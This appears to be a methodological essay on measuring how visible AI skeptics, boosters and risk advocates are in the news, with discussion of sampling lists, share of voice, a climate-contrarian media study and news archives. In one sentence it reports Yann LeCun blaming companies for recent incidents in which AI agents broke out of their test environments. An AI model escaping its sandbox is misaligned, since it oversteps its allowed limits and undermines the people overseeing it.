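# Measuring the Public Visibility of AI Skeptics, Boosters and Risk Advocates

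## The three camps and what visibility means

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) has three main camps. AI skeptics argue that others overstate what current AI can do or what it is worth. Boosters promote AI's benefits and its rapid development, often with a commercial stake in the outcome. Risk advocates warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. All three compete for news coverage, airtime, readers and influence with governments, and each complains about how much the others get. Many of these complaints are about quantity, so a researcher can check them against a news archive.

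The quarrel was especially loud in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, quit Anthropic and told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), probably the best-known skeptic, called Coxon "the media darling of the moment" and complained of a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The technology critic Karl Bode (2026) went further in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, writing that the press spent most of a week in a frenzy over extinction while hardly using words such as "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation".

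Boosters have the same complaint about the same people. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcast No Priors that "90% of the messaging is all around the end of the world", along with doom and pessimism, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. Other boosters say they face a well-financed doomsday "cult", according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate by the news agency AFP. On the risk advocates' side the grievance has more to do with power than with airtime. Michel Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, observes that people from the AI safety movement hold no positions of power in Donald Trump's White House and are frequent targets there. (Justen works at a journalism centre whose funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety work, and discloses this.)

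Huang's 90% is the most useful of these claims because it is a number, but it is hard to test as stated. In the same conversation, Huang objected to academics and chief executives who take dystopian scenarios to governments, so by "messaging" he might have meant those briefings, news coverage, or everything anyone says about AI. The figure also covers both extinction and pessimism in general, so a pessimistic column about office jobs would count. Bode's claim about missing words is easier to test, since a word search through two weeks of articles would be enough.

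Other complaints are only partly about quantity. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". A count could establish how many of the people who tell that story work for AI companies, but not that they imposed it on anyone. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that executives' talk of apocalypse is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms of data centers and military AI. To test whether this talk works as a distraction, researchers would have to check whether coverage of those harms, or public concern about them, fell when the warnings multiplied.

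### Who belongs to each camp

The obvious boosters are Huang, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Risk advocates include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Marcus is a skeptic, and so are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-wrote the book *The AI Con*.

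Published guides divide the debate in different ways. AFP's guide has "doomers", accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and, though it fits less well, OpenAI). It groups them by how fast they think AI should be built, which leaves no place for people who think the technology works worse than its makers claim. The closest to a skeptic in the guide is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who appears next to the accelerationists because he considers the warnings of existential danger overblown.

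Justen instead groups people by community. To count as a tribe, a group's members must see AI as more than a product, share beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie and have common infrastructure such as annual events, funders or online forums. Justen identifies an AI safety tribe, an ethics-and-bias tribe that has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, a "Tech Right" that absorbed the earlier accelerationists, and the populist base of Trump's movement, which distrusts big technology companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, get only an honorable mention. Their essay drew wide attention, but nobody runs conferences, lobbies or spends millions to promote its thesis.

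*VET* (Morris, 2026) puts skeptics in categories of their own. Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts narratives by how they portray AI: whether it is good or bad (valence), how well it works (effectiveness), and how fast it will improve and spread (trajectory). Hype and Doom both portray AI as strong and fast-moving, but it is good in Hype and bad in Doom. In Denial, AI is bad, weak and slow-moving, and Morris's examples are Bender, Hanna and Marcus. Narayanan and Kapoor represent a milder narrative, Normalcy, in which AI is neutral to good, moderately effective and slow-moving. For counting purposes, both Denial and Normalcy fall broadly within AI skepticism as defined above.

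These differences affect the results of any count. A researcher who took the names from AFP's guide would conclude that skeptics of AI's capabilities get little coverage, simply because the guide includes almost none of them. Some people also fit two camps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is AFP's leading industry doomer and one of Morris's examples of Hype.

The word "skeptic" is also hard to pin down. In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided opinion into a camp that thinks AI is real and dangerous and a camp that thinks it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about who the skeptics were and what they believed. A skeptic can still think AI is harmful, and Marcus says that it is already doing damage. AI can be both ineffective and a threat if the harm comes from institutions that rely on a system that works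 badly, though Morris sees a conflict in narratives that describe it as both.

Skeptics also face much stronger systems than they did in 2023. By June 2026, Morris could cite a model that scored 87.6% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, as well as AI solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and serious security flaws that AI had found and human experts had missed. A skeptic who says that such systems are of no real use is now wrong. Whether they are worth the money is still an open question, and it is the one Marcus emphasizes most. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that price wars and the cost of training and running models leave little room for profit, and that reliability may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Marcus has made the financial argument since August 2023, so it is not a retreat, but it is different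 from claiming that the technology does not work. A tally of skeptics' coverage from 2023 to 2026 will combine the two claims unless the researcher separates them.

The other camps have also shifted. Lennard recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk all joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026, so three people who sell AI are also among those who warn against it. Huang is still a booster. In a July interview with Axios (2026), he called both the prediction that AI will end humanity and the prediction that it will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense".

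### Appearance, audience and effect

People who say that a camp "dominates the conversation" may mean that its members appear often, that they draw a large audience, or that they get the results they want. Visibility covers the first two meanings, because it is how often a person or idea appears where the public can see it and how many people see it. Influence is a change in what people believe, decide or do that would not have happened without the speaker.

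Appearances are the easiest to count. A mention is any occurrence of a person's name in a text. A quotation is a statement that the text attributes to the person, directly or in paraphrase. A person can be mentioned much more often than they are quoted. Bode's essay, for example, brings up Coxon's resignation only to belittle it, but still counts as a mention of Coxon. Invitations to speak are also appearances. Researchers can use these counts to find out whom editors, producers and conference organizers choose to put before the public.

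These figures are crude, though. On September 15, 2026 the BBC played clips of Altman, Huang and the US senator Bernie Sanders, who considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and then gave Marcus a chance to rebut them. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, describes the experience as nearly nauseating but grants that the clips were newsworthy. A simple tally would count one appearance for each of the four, without distinguishing a short clip from a live interview or recording who spoke last. It would still record that Marcus, a skeptic who objects to the airtime others get, was on the BBC that evening.

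Searches, page views, followers and subscriptions are evidence of whom people look for and whom they choose to keep hearing from. They may not match the count of appearances. Television can make a name familiar even if few viewers look it up, and a newsletter writer may have a large and loyal readership but rarely appear in news archives. A person's follower count can also miss part of the audience for their ideas. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces the view that AI merely autocompletes sentences largely to Emily Bender, and cites a social media post in that vein with more than 70,000 likes.

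Effect is much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In July, for example, Axios described Huang as influential with the Trump administration. In September, when Huang suggested that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear to sell products, Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) called his comments highly influential among investors and in the same sentence warned that he risked losing control of the narrative. So a person may have the attention of officials and investors while public discussion moves away from his views. But these are reporters' judgments, and confirming them would require evidence of a decision by the administration, or a shift in investment, that would not have happened without Huang.

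Timing is weak evidence for this. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell while the September warnings filled the news. The warnings may have contributed, but share prices move for many reasons. Access to power does not always produce results, either. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies tried in July 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and according to Justen the measure failed by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directed against state AI laws, with Sacks standing beside him. An assessment of Sacks's influence in July would have been very different from one in December. Experiments that show a message to some people and not to others give better evidence of changes in belief, and their results may also depend on how much the audience trusts the speaker.

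### Shares, lists and averages

Share of voice is one person's or group's portion of all the mentions or quotations in a count. If a researcher finds 1,000 quotations about AI and 200 come from skeptics, the skeptics' share of voice is 20%. Because shares have to add up to 100%, a camp can receive more coverage than ever before and still lose share if another camp's coverage grows faster. This may partly explain why so many people in this debate feel crowded out even when they appear on national television.

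A share also depends on the sampling frame, which is the list of people, articles or events from which a researcher draws the sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studied how the press in different countries covers AI risks. Eighteen American outlets supplied 48% of the articles in its sample. *The Guardian* supplied 803 of the 2,114 British articles, or 38%, and *The Times of India* 584 of the 1,255 Indian ones, or 47%. If *The Guardian* favors certain kinds of speaker, a result for "the British press" from such a sample will partly reflect that preference.

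Those figures show concentration among newspapers. Among speakers, concentration is the degree to which a few people account for most of their group's visibility, and it can make averages misleading. In the following invented example, each camp has five members, and a researcher counts their mentions in the news for one month.

| Camp (invented data) | Mentions of each member | Total | Share of voice | Mean | Median |
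|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 400, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 450 | 53% | 90 | 10 |
| Risk advocates | 100, 60, 50, 30, 10 | 250 | 29% | 50 | 50 |
| Skeptics | 40, 40, 35, 25, 10 | 150 | 18% | 30 | 35 |

Boosters receive more than half of all mentions. But risk advocates have the highest median, which is the figure for the middle person when a camp's members are ranked by mentions, and boosters have the lowest. The boosters' mean, their total divided by the number of people, is 90 mentions. One booster has more than four times that many, and the other four have 20 or fewer. Without the most-mentioned booster, the camp's share of voice drops from 53% to 11%.

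This table supports both a skeptic's claim that boosters are everywhere and a booster's claim that the typical booster goes unheard. The first claim rests on the total, which is the better guide to what a newspaper reader comes across in a month. The second rests on the median, which is the better guide to how visible an ordinary member of the camp is.

The median has its own weakness because it depends on the sampling frame. If a researcher adds ten obscure boosters with two mentions each, the camp's total rises only from 450 to 470, but its median falls from 10 to 2, even though the coverage hasn't changed. Comparing medians therefore means little unless the researcher picked the members of every camp by the same rule.

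## Deciding whom to count and how to classify them

A count of mentions starts with a list of names, and the choice of names can determine which side gets more mentions. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 climate contrarians, who publicly dispute the scientific consensus on climate change, with 386 highly cited climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, but the scientists led by 38% when the comparison used shorter lists and only mainstream outlets.

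The study is useful here for its method and does not imply that AI skeptics resemble climate contrarians. Nearly all climate scientists accept the position that contrarians attack, while leading AI researchers disagree about where AI is going. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work that underlies today's AI systems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

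### How the climate study chose its names

To find contrarians, Petersen and colleagues merged three overlapping lists. The first list covered people who had spoken since 2008 at climate conferences run by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that rejects the consensus. The second covered the lead authors on a 2015 report that Heartland helped produce. The third came from DeSmog, a website that profiles people it accuses of spreading climate disinformation. The merged list included academics, politicians and business people.

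To find scientists, the authors collected about 200,000 research articles on climate change from Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. They added up each scientist's citations for those articles and kept the 386 most cited, to match the number of contrarians.

They then searched Media Cloud, an open archive of online news and blogs, for articles that contained a person's full name and the word "climate", according to the accompanying dataset, *Juxtaposition of climate change contrarians and scientists in the media* (2019). The articles ran from January 2000 to October 2016. The authors ended the period there so that coverage of the US presidential election would not distort the totals.

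Under these rules, a scientist could get onto the list by writing influential papers without ever speaking to a reporter. Contrarians got onto theirs by giving talks, contributing to a public campaign or attracting DeSmog's attention, so many of them were already active in public debate. This difference in selection made some gap in coverage likely from the start. The median contrarian appeared in 22.5 articles, compared with five for the median scientist.

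### One archive, four results

The authors ran the comparison with the full lists and with shorter ones, and in all outlets as well as in 30 mainstream ones.

| Names counted | Outlets counted | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 on each list | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians by 49% |
| All 386 on each list | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians by 0.8% |
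| 224 on each list | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians by 5% |
| 224 on each list | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists by 38% |

The authors compared the 224 contrarians who have at least one article in the Web of Science data with the 224 most cited scientists. (The paper gives the gap between 16,670 and 15,896 as 1%, but it is nearly 5%.) Some contrarians on this shorter list may have published no climate research at all, because matching papers to people by surname and initials sometimes credits a person with a namesake's work.

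Most of the 49% gap came from contrarians without publications. Each total counts an article once, even if it names several people on the list, so removing people lowers the total only by the number of articles that name no one else on the list. Removing the 162 unpublished contrarians cut the contrarian total by 9,402 articles, or 36%, while removing 162 names from the scientists' list cut its total by only 1,634 articles, or 9%. The gap between the groups shrank from 8,542 articles to 774.

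The choice of outlets mattered about as much. The researchers picked the 30 mainstream outlets by hand, including *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Fox News, which together supplied 11% of all the articles. The full lists received almost equal coverage in the mainstream outlets, because contrarians got more of their coverage from blogs and smaller sites.

The four results answer different questions. The count across all outlets shows which names turn up across the whole web. The last row shows that the mainstream press does not favor published dissenters over leading scientists. The paper's abstract includes the 49% gap and the near tie in mainstream outlets but omits the scientists' 38% lead, so someone who read only the abstract would not know that any version of the count favored the scientists.

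### Objections to the climate study

The climate scientist Judith Curry, who was on the contrarian list, called the study the worst paper she had ever seen in a reputable journal. Her first objection, in the post *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'*, was that the study compared unlike groups. The contrarian list mixed scientists with journalists and political figures such as Rex Tillerson and Nigel Lawson. Curry argued that if politicians and campaigners count on one side, then Al Gore and Greta Thunberg belong on the other, but neither could get onto a list ranked by scientific citations. A reader commenting on the post suggested that people active in Greenpeace would be a fair counterpart to the contrarians. The study's own figures support Curry's objection, since most of the gap disappeared when the authors compared published researchers with each other.

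Curry also objected to the sources of the names. She wrote that DeSmog is a partisan activist group and should not decide which scientists are contrarians. The Heartland speaker list even included Scott Denning, who according to Curry strongly supports the consensus and had gone to an early Heartland conference to say so.

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, replied that they had defined a contrarian as anyone who appeared in their three sources. They had chosen those sources because most of the people named in them had spread contrarian views, or because organizations or the media had relied on those people to represent such views. Denning meets that definition, which is a good reason to doubt it. They also reported that 226 names came from Heartland and the related reports and 160 from DeSmog, so Curry's complaint about DeSmog affects about two-fifths of the list.

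The authors said that "contrarian" just means a person who takes a position opposed to the majority's, and is not a negative term. People on the list may disagree, especially since one of the authors had said in a press release that it was time to stop giving them visibility.

Eight people qualified for both lists. Some shared a surname with a prolific climate scientist, and the citations weren't really theirs, while a few had contributed considerably to climate research and had also been associated with contrarian views. The authors kept all eight on the contrarian list. They made up only 2% of its 386 names, so this probably made little difference to the totals, but it meant that nobody could be counted as both a leading climate scientist and a contrarian.

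The authors acknowledged that the difference in composition was the most significant limitation of their comparison. Given how they had picked the names, they said, it would be "tautological" to show only that contrarians get more coverage or that scientists get more citations. Their finding was about the combination of coverage and scientific output. Published contrarians averaged 15.4 news articles for every research article in the data, while the top 224 scientists averaged 1.04. But this ratio also depends on the lists, because a scientist with hundreds of papers needs hundreds of news articles to reach 1. The authors also checked the 162 less cited scientists and got 1.66, but these were still among the 386 most cited in the field.

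They also maintained that excluding any of the contrarians would not qualitatively change the results. That is plausible for Denning or for the eight people on both lists, but not true of the 162 contrarians without publications, whose removal erased most of the gap in the original paper. The authors anonymized the names in their data files to protect people's privacy, which makes it harder for a critic to recount without the politicians.

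### Three questions instead of one label

AI has no equivalent of Web of Science for identifying the leading experts on its future, and existing guides classify people by different criteria. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides. Its lead picture shows the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Fei-Fei Li with Hinton, Dario Amodei, David Sacks and the populist commentator Steve Bannon. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier (2023) grouped people partly by motive, separating those who worried about distant risks or present harms from those who wanted revenue or national security. Motives are a poor basis for a count because the coder who assigns the labels has to guess them.

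People's statements and employers are easier to check. A coder can ask three separate questions about each person: how capable they expect AI to become, how dangerous they think it is, and whether they profit from it. The table gives the answers for ten people. An asterisk marks an answer based on someone else's description or on a statement by the person's organization.

| Person | How capable will AI become? | How dangerous is it? | Commercial stake | Date of evidence |
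|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Very capable (inferred) | Could be catastrophic | Runs OpenAI | 2023, Sept. 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Very capable (inferred) | Could be catastrophic | Runs Anthropic | 2023, Sept. 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Very capable (inferred) | Could be catastrophic (inferred) | Owns a stake in xAI | 2023, Sept. 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Very capable (inferred)* | Could be catastrophic* | Formerly at Google | Sept.–Oct. 2026 |
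| Jensen Huang | No answer | Not catastrophic | Runs Nvidia | July 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Much more capable, with new methods | Not catastrophic | Chairs AMI Labs | June–Oct. 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | Human-level eventually, with new methods | Already harmful | Books, newsletter | Dec. 2024–Nov. 2026 |
| Arvind Narayanan | Powerful, but a "normal technology" | Harmful, not catastrophic* | Books | Dec. 2024 and later |
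| Timnit Gebru | No answer | Harmful, but preventably so* | Founded a nonprofit | Dec. 2024 |
| Emily Bender | Rejects the question | Already harmful | Books | Jan. 2026 |

Altman and Amodei are hard to classify because they sell the technology they warn about. Kaste recounts in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that both signed a 2023 public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". Both also joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Neither act directly shows how capable they expect AI to become, but it is hard to see how a weak system could wipe out humanity. The two get the same answers on the three questions, but the AFP guide published by eNCA puts Amodei among the doomers and Altman in the cautious middle, largely because OpenAI talks about the dangers while speeding ahead and courting the White House.

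Musk also fits both the booster and risk advocate labels. According to eNCA, he was OpenAI's first investor and backed it partly out of fear that Google would control AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems, and he now has his own AI company, xAI. Signing the letter is weaker evidence that someone is a risk advocate than signing the extinction statement, because a person can want a pause for other reasons.

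These executives' warnings count as warnings whether or not they are sincere, so a coder does not have to judge sincerity. Critics call Amodei's position hypocritical, and some people suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that Altman and Amodei's warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Researchers who suspect that money shapes the warnings can use the column on commercial stakes to compare executives with people such as Hinton, who no longer works for Google.

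LeCun may be the hardest person to place. He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed the companies' bad design for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that at a forum in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. But he thinks that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

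So far that makes LeCun a skeptic. But he left Meta to build what he considers a better kind of AI, a "world model" that learns to predict what will happen around it. He has also warned that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they increase prices, while raising $1 billion for his own company (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He is a skeptic about his competitors' products and at least partly a booster of his own, so a count that allows only one label per person would leave out one of these positions.

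Marcus is easier to classify if the coder separates his views on present systems from his views on future ones. In December 2024, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but not soon and not from LLMs alone. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because the work had needed extensive human guidance. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) had written that the company's new mathematical system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever trick with no use outside mathematics. His long-term forecast is about the same as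 in 2024, but he is more impressed by what AI can already do, a change that a list based on his 2024 position would miss.

Narayanan, Gebru and Bender criticize claims about AI for different reasons, but none of them predicts extinction. Riley puts Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor in a moderate wing that likes AI, sees real harms in some uses and thinks people should worry less about doom. Gebru founded DAIR, a nonprofit research institute that holds that AI "is not inevitable" and that its harms are preventable. Neither statement answers the question about capability, so the table leaves Gebru's answer out. It also omits Huang's, because his dismissal in July of predictions of extinction and mass unemployment was not a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

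In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) disputes that "AI" is a single thing and describes her book with Alex Hanna as an attempt to reject a framing that boosters and doomers share. Placing her on a scale from weak AI to strong AI would attribute to her a position she hasn't taken. The coder should record her rejection of the question as a separate answer.

Books and newsletters complicate the third question. Marcus, Narayanan and Bender all sell books about AI, and so do people in the other camps, so income from writing does not distinguish the camps. It still gives an author a reason to seek attention. The simplest solution is to record this income separately from owning or working for a company that sells AI.

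### How much the labels can change a count

In this invented example, a researcher finds 1,000 mentions in a month. Executives who sell AI and also warn of catastrophe receive 500, executives who sell AI without such warnings receive 200, risk advocates with no commercial stake receive 150, and skeptics receive 150. The researcher can classify the first group in three ways.

| Rule for executives who warn (invented data) | Boosters | Risk advocates | Skeptics |
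|---|---|---|---|
| Count them by what they say about danger | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Count them by what they sell | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Count them in both camps | 70% | 65% | 15% |

A skeptic can cite the 65% in the first row as evidence that doomers dominate the news, and a risk advocate can cite the 70% in the second as evidence that industry does. Both percentages include the same 500 mentions of the same few executives. Neither figure is dishonest, but a researcher who publishes only one of them takes a side without telling the reader.

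The last row adds up to 150% because it counts the disputed mentions twice. It best describes how often the public hears each message, provided the researcher says that the figures overlap. If shares must add up to 100%, the researcher can split each disputed mention evenly between boosters and risk advocates, which gives them 45% and 40%. The even split is somewhat arbitrary, since the same executive may speak only as a booster at a product launch and only as a risk advocate on a panel about extinction.

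### Who counts as a skeptic

Skeptics are a small camp in this example, and they may also be the hardest to list. Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps after a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, where he was struck by the distance between insiders who criticize AI and outsiders who do so in newsletters and on social networks. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in early December, he placed the insiders mostly in the "real and dangerous" camp and the outsiders in the "fake and sucks" camp. According to Newton, people in the second camp believe that LLMs cannot lead to superintelligence, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will probably never get their money back.

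Newton used Marcus as his main example, although he conceded in the same essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that he fits neither description. He wrote that AI is real, that LLMs are wildly overrated, and that they are already dangerous because people can use unreliable systems for propaganda or for choosing military targets. He did not object to being called a "skeptic" and described himself as one of the better-known ones.

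Newton's two camps don't work as a way to classify people, because they leave no room for someone with Marcus's combination of views. Newton was still right that AI would keep getting more capable, and that skeptics who dwelt on its mistakes were underrating it. He defended his account in a Platformer follow-up, *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. According to Marcus's roundup of the criticism, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, David Karpf, a professor who generally admires Newton's reporting, thought Newton was missing the point. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf summarized his own position as AI is real but the hype is manufactured, which doesn't fit Newton's scheme either.

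The replies also produced two rival lists of skeptics with little overlap. Marcus complained that Newton had ignored everyone else in the field, and he named fifteen other people. Riley named 33 people and sorted them into nine groups, one of which consisted only of Marcus. If Marcus is counted on his own list, the two lists contain 42 people, of whom seven appear on both: Marcus, Bender, Abeba Birhane, Chomba Bupe, Brian Merchant, Melanie Mitchell and Ed Zitron.

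Neither author tried to be complete, which explains some of the mismatch. But Marcus and Riley are friends who share many views and wrote within about a week of each other, and their samples were still very different. A researcher from another camp could easily produce a third. When Riley asked Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the site Pivot to AI. Riley thought that this group came closest to believing that AI is fake or sucks, and that Newton had mistaken it for the whole movement.

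Labels can also fit the people they describe. Riley listed the programmer Simon Willison as a "technical" skeptic, someone who studies what AI can do and enjoys finding its faults, but added "I think?". Willison (2024) said the description sounded right. Asking people whether a label fits them takes little effort, but few published guides mention it.

Some critics think the labels do damage. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* argues that the public conversation often excludes skeptics until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. In January 2026 Bender objected to an essay about "AI denialism" by an AI company's chief executive, because the word suggests that opponents are afraid, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking. A researcher who used it as a category name would be repeating one side's argument. Calling risk advocates "doomers" raises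 a similar problem.

### Building a list that others can check

The researcher should write down the rules for inclusion before looking at any counts, because knowing how often the news mentions someone makes it tempting to add them to a camp. A workable rule might admit anyone who has made at least two public statements in the past year about AI's capabilities, dangers or benefits. The same rule should apply to every camp. The climate study identified one group through its public campaigning and the other through its research, and no later adjustment could fully separate that choice from the result. If one camp contains many chief executives and another mostly academics, the researcher can also compare executives with executives and academics with academics, as the climate study did in part with its shorter lists.

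Each classification needs a date and a supporting statement, preferably in the person's own words, because opponents' descriptions are unreliable. LeCun, for instance, told Forlini that Amodei is "totally into" Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder aligned with effective altruism. Amodei denies being an adherent of that movement, which is much concerned with AI's risks. When people change their minds, the researcher should start a new entry from that date and leave older articles under the old entry. Otherwise a count from 2023 to 2026 will include an executive's earlier sales talk under risk advocates because the executive later called for a slowdown.

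Researchers should count people who fit two camps in both. They can publish this double count next to a version that splits those people's mentions between the camps, so readers can see how much the results depend on a few people. An "unclear" category is also useful, because coders who have to choose a camp will invent an answer for someone like Gebru, whose most prominent work is not about how capable AI will become.

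Two people should classify the names independently, using the same statements and without seeing the counts. Their work is usually tested for intercoder reliability, which is how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that each coder labels 80% of the list as boosters. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 68% of the names (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement of 84% is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of reliability, of 0.5. The names on which the coders differ are worth publishing, since they are probably the ones that critics will dispute.

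Finally, the researcher should repeat the searches with someone else's list, ideally from someone who expects a different answer. For skeptics, that could mean using Marcus's names and then Riley's. For the debate as a whole, it could mean counting LeCun with the accelerationists, as AFP did, and then with the skeptics. If the same camp leads under every reasonable list, the finding is fairly safe. If the leading camp depends on the list, as it did in the climate study, the researcher should report the range of results and name the people who account for it.

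## Counting named people in news archives

With a list of names, a researcher can search a news archive for each person and count the articles. The climate study used this method. The totals depend on what the researcher searches and which results they exclude, and some of these choices favor one camp.

### From a name to a number

The researcher first fixes the outlets and dates, preferably by a simple rule such as "the 20 newspapers with the largest circulation". A short period favors whoever happened to be in the news. A count of September 2026 alone would include coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the executives' calls for a slowdown, so it would probably make risk advocates look more prominent than they were over the whole year. A twelve-month count with monthly totals shows such peaks.

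The search also needs to include variant spellings of each name. Geoffrey Hinton is often called Geoff, and Yann LeCun's surname is sometimes written as two words. Names in other scripts need separate entries, since a search in Latin letters would miss the Korean report on LeCun's speech in Seoul, which spells his name 얀 르쿤. Searching for surnames alone finds more articles but also more wrong ones, especially for "Marcus", which is a common first name, and less so for "Bengio", which is rare. Newspapers usually give a person's full name at least once, so requiring the full name treats everyone about equally.

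AI keywords then narrow the results to relevant articles. They help when a person shares a name with someone else, as the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan does with a basketball player, or is famous for other things. Keyword lists vary a lot. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) used 40 terms, including "virtual reality" and "weapons system" but not "superintelligence". When Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues searched Canadian newspapers for *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), the French abbreviation "IA" also returned articles about iA, a financial group, and video game reviews that used "IA" to mean computer-controlled characters. They kept these articles as part of the wider discussion of AI, but a count of experts should exclude them.

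Adding keywords to a name search does not exclude every wrong match. A search for "Alan Turing" and "artificial intelligence" will find articles about the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, that are not about Turing himself.

News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, so one interview can produce dozens of hits. Researchers who want to know whom journalists choose to write about should count the story once, while those who want to know how many places a reader could have come across the name should keep the copies and say so.

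Results also depend on whether the researcher counts articles or every appearance of a name. In the Canadian newspapers, the physicist Stephen Hawking had 71 mentions and Jean-François Gagné, who co-founded the Montreal company Element AI, had 65. But Hawking's mentions came from 63 articles and Gagné's from only 32. Articles are usually the better unit, because a long profile may repeat its subject's name twenty times without reaching more readers.

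Finally, someone has to read a sample of the search results to estimate how many are relevant. Suppose a search finds 1,000 articles for one person, and a check of 100 random ones shows that 80 concern that person and AI. The best estimate is 800 relevant articles, give or take about 80. Error rates differ between people, so each heavily covered name needs its own sample. Reading the search results doesn't show which relevant articles the search missed. To check for those, the researcher can read every AI article in one newspaper for a few weeks and see whether the search found all the ones that name someone on the list.

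### What the archives hold

Two archives can be about the same size and still cover mostly different outlets. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares two free collections for the first half of 2023. GDELT, a database of news from around the world, had 96 million articles, and Common Crawl News, a store of captured web pages, had 104 million. Only 5.4% of the web domains in the two collections appeared in both.

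| Archive | What it holds | What the user gets | Some known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Cloud (free) | Over 1.8 billion online news stories | Counts, percentages and links, but no article text | Uneven coverage of topics and regions |
| GDELT (free) | Broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages | Links, names and themes, but usually no article text | Nearly all of the second half of June 2025 |
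| Common Crawl News (free) | Web pages captured since 2016 | Whole pages, which the user has to process | Pages that the crawler never captured |
| Factiva and LexisNexis (paid) | Licensed publications | Searches, and the text of some articles | Smaller languages (Factiva), small local outlets (LexisNexis) |

Media Cloud, which the climate study used, is probably the easiest free archive for counting names. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user picks the outlets, dates and search terms and gets the number of matching stories per day. The site also shows these stories as a percentage of everything those outlets published. The percentage helps when comparing several years, because raw counts for every name will rise if the archive collects more articles.

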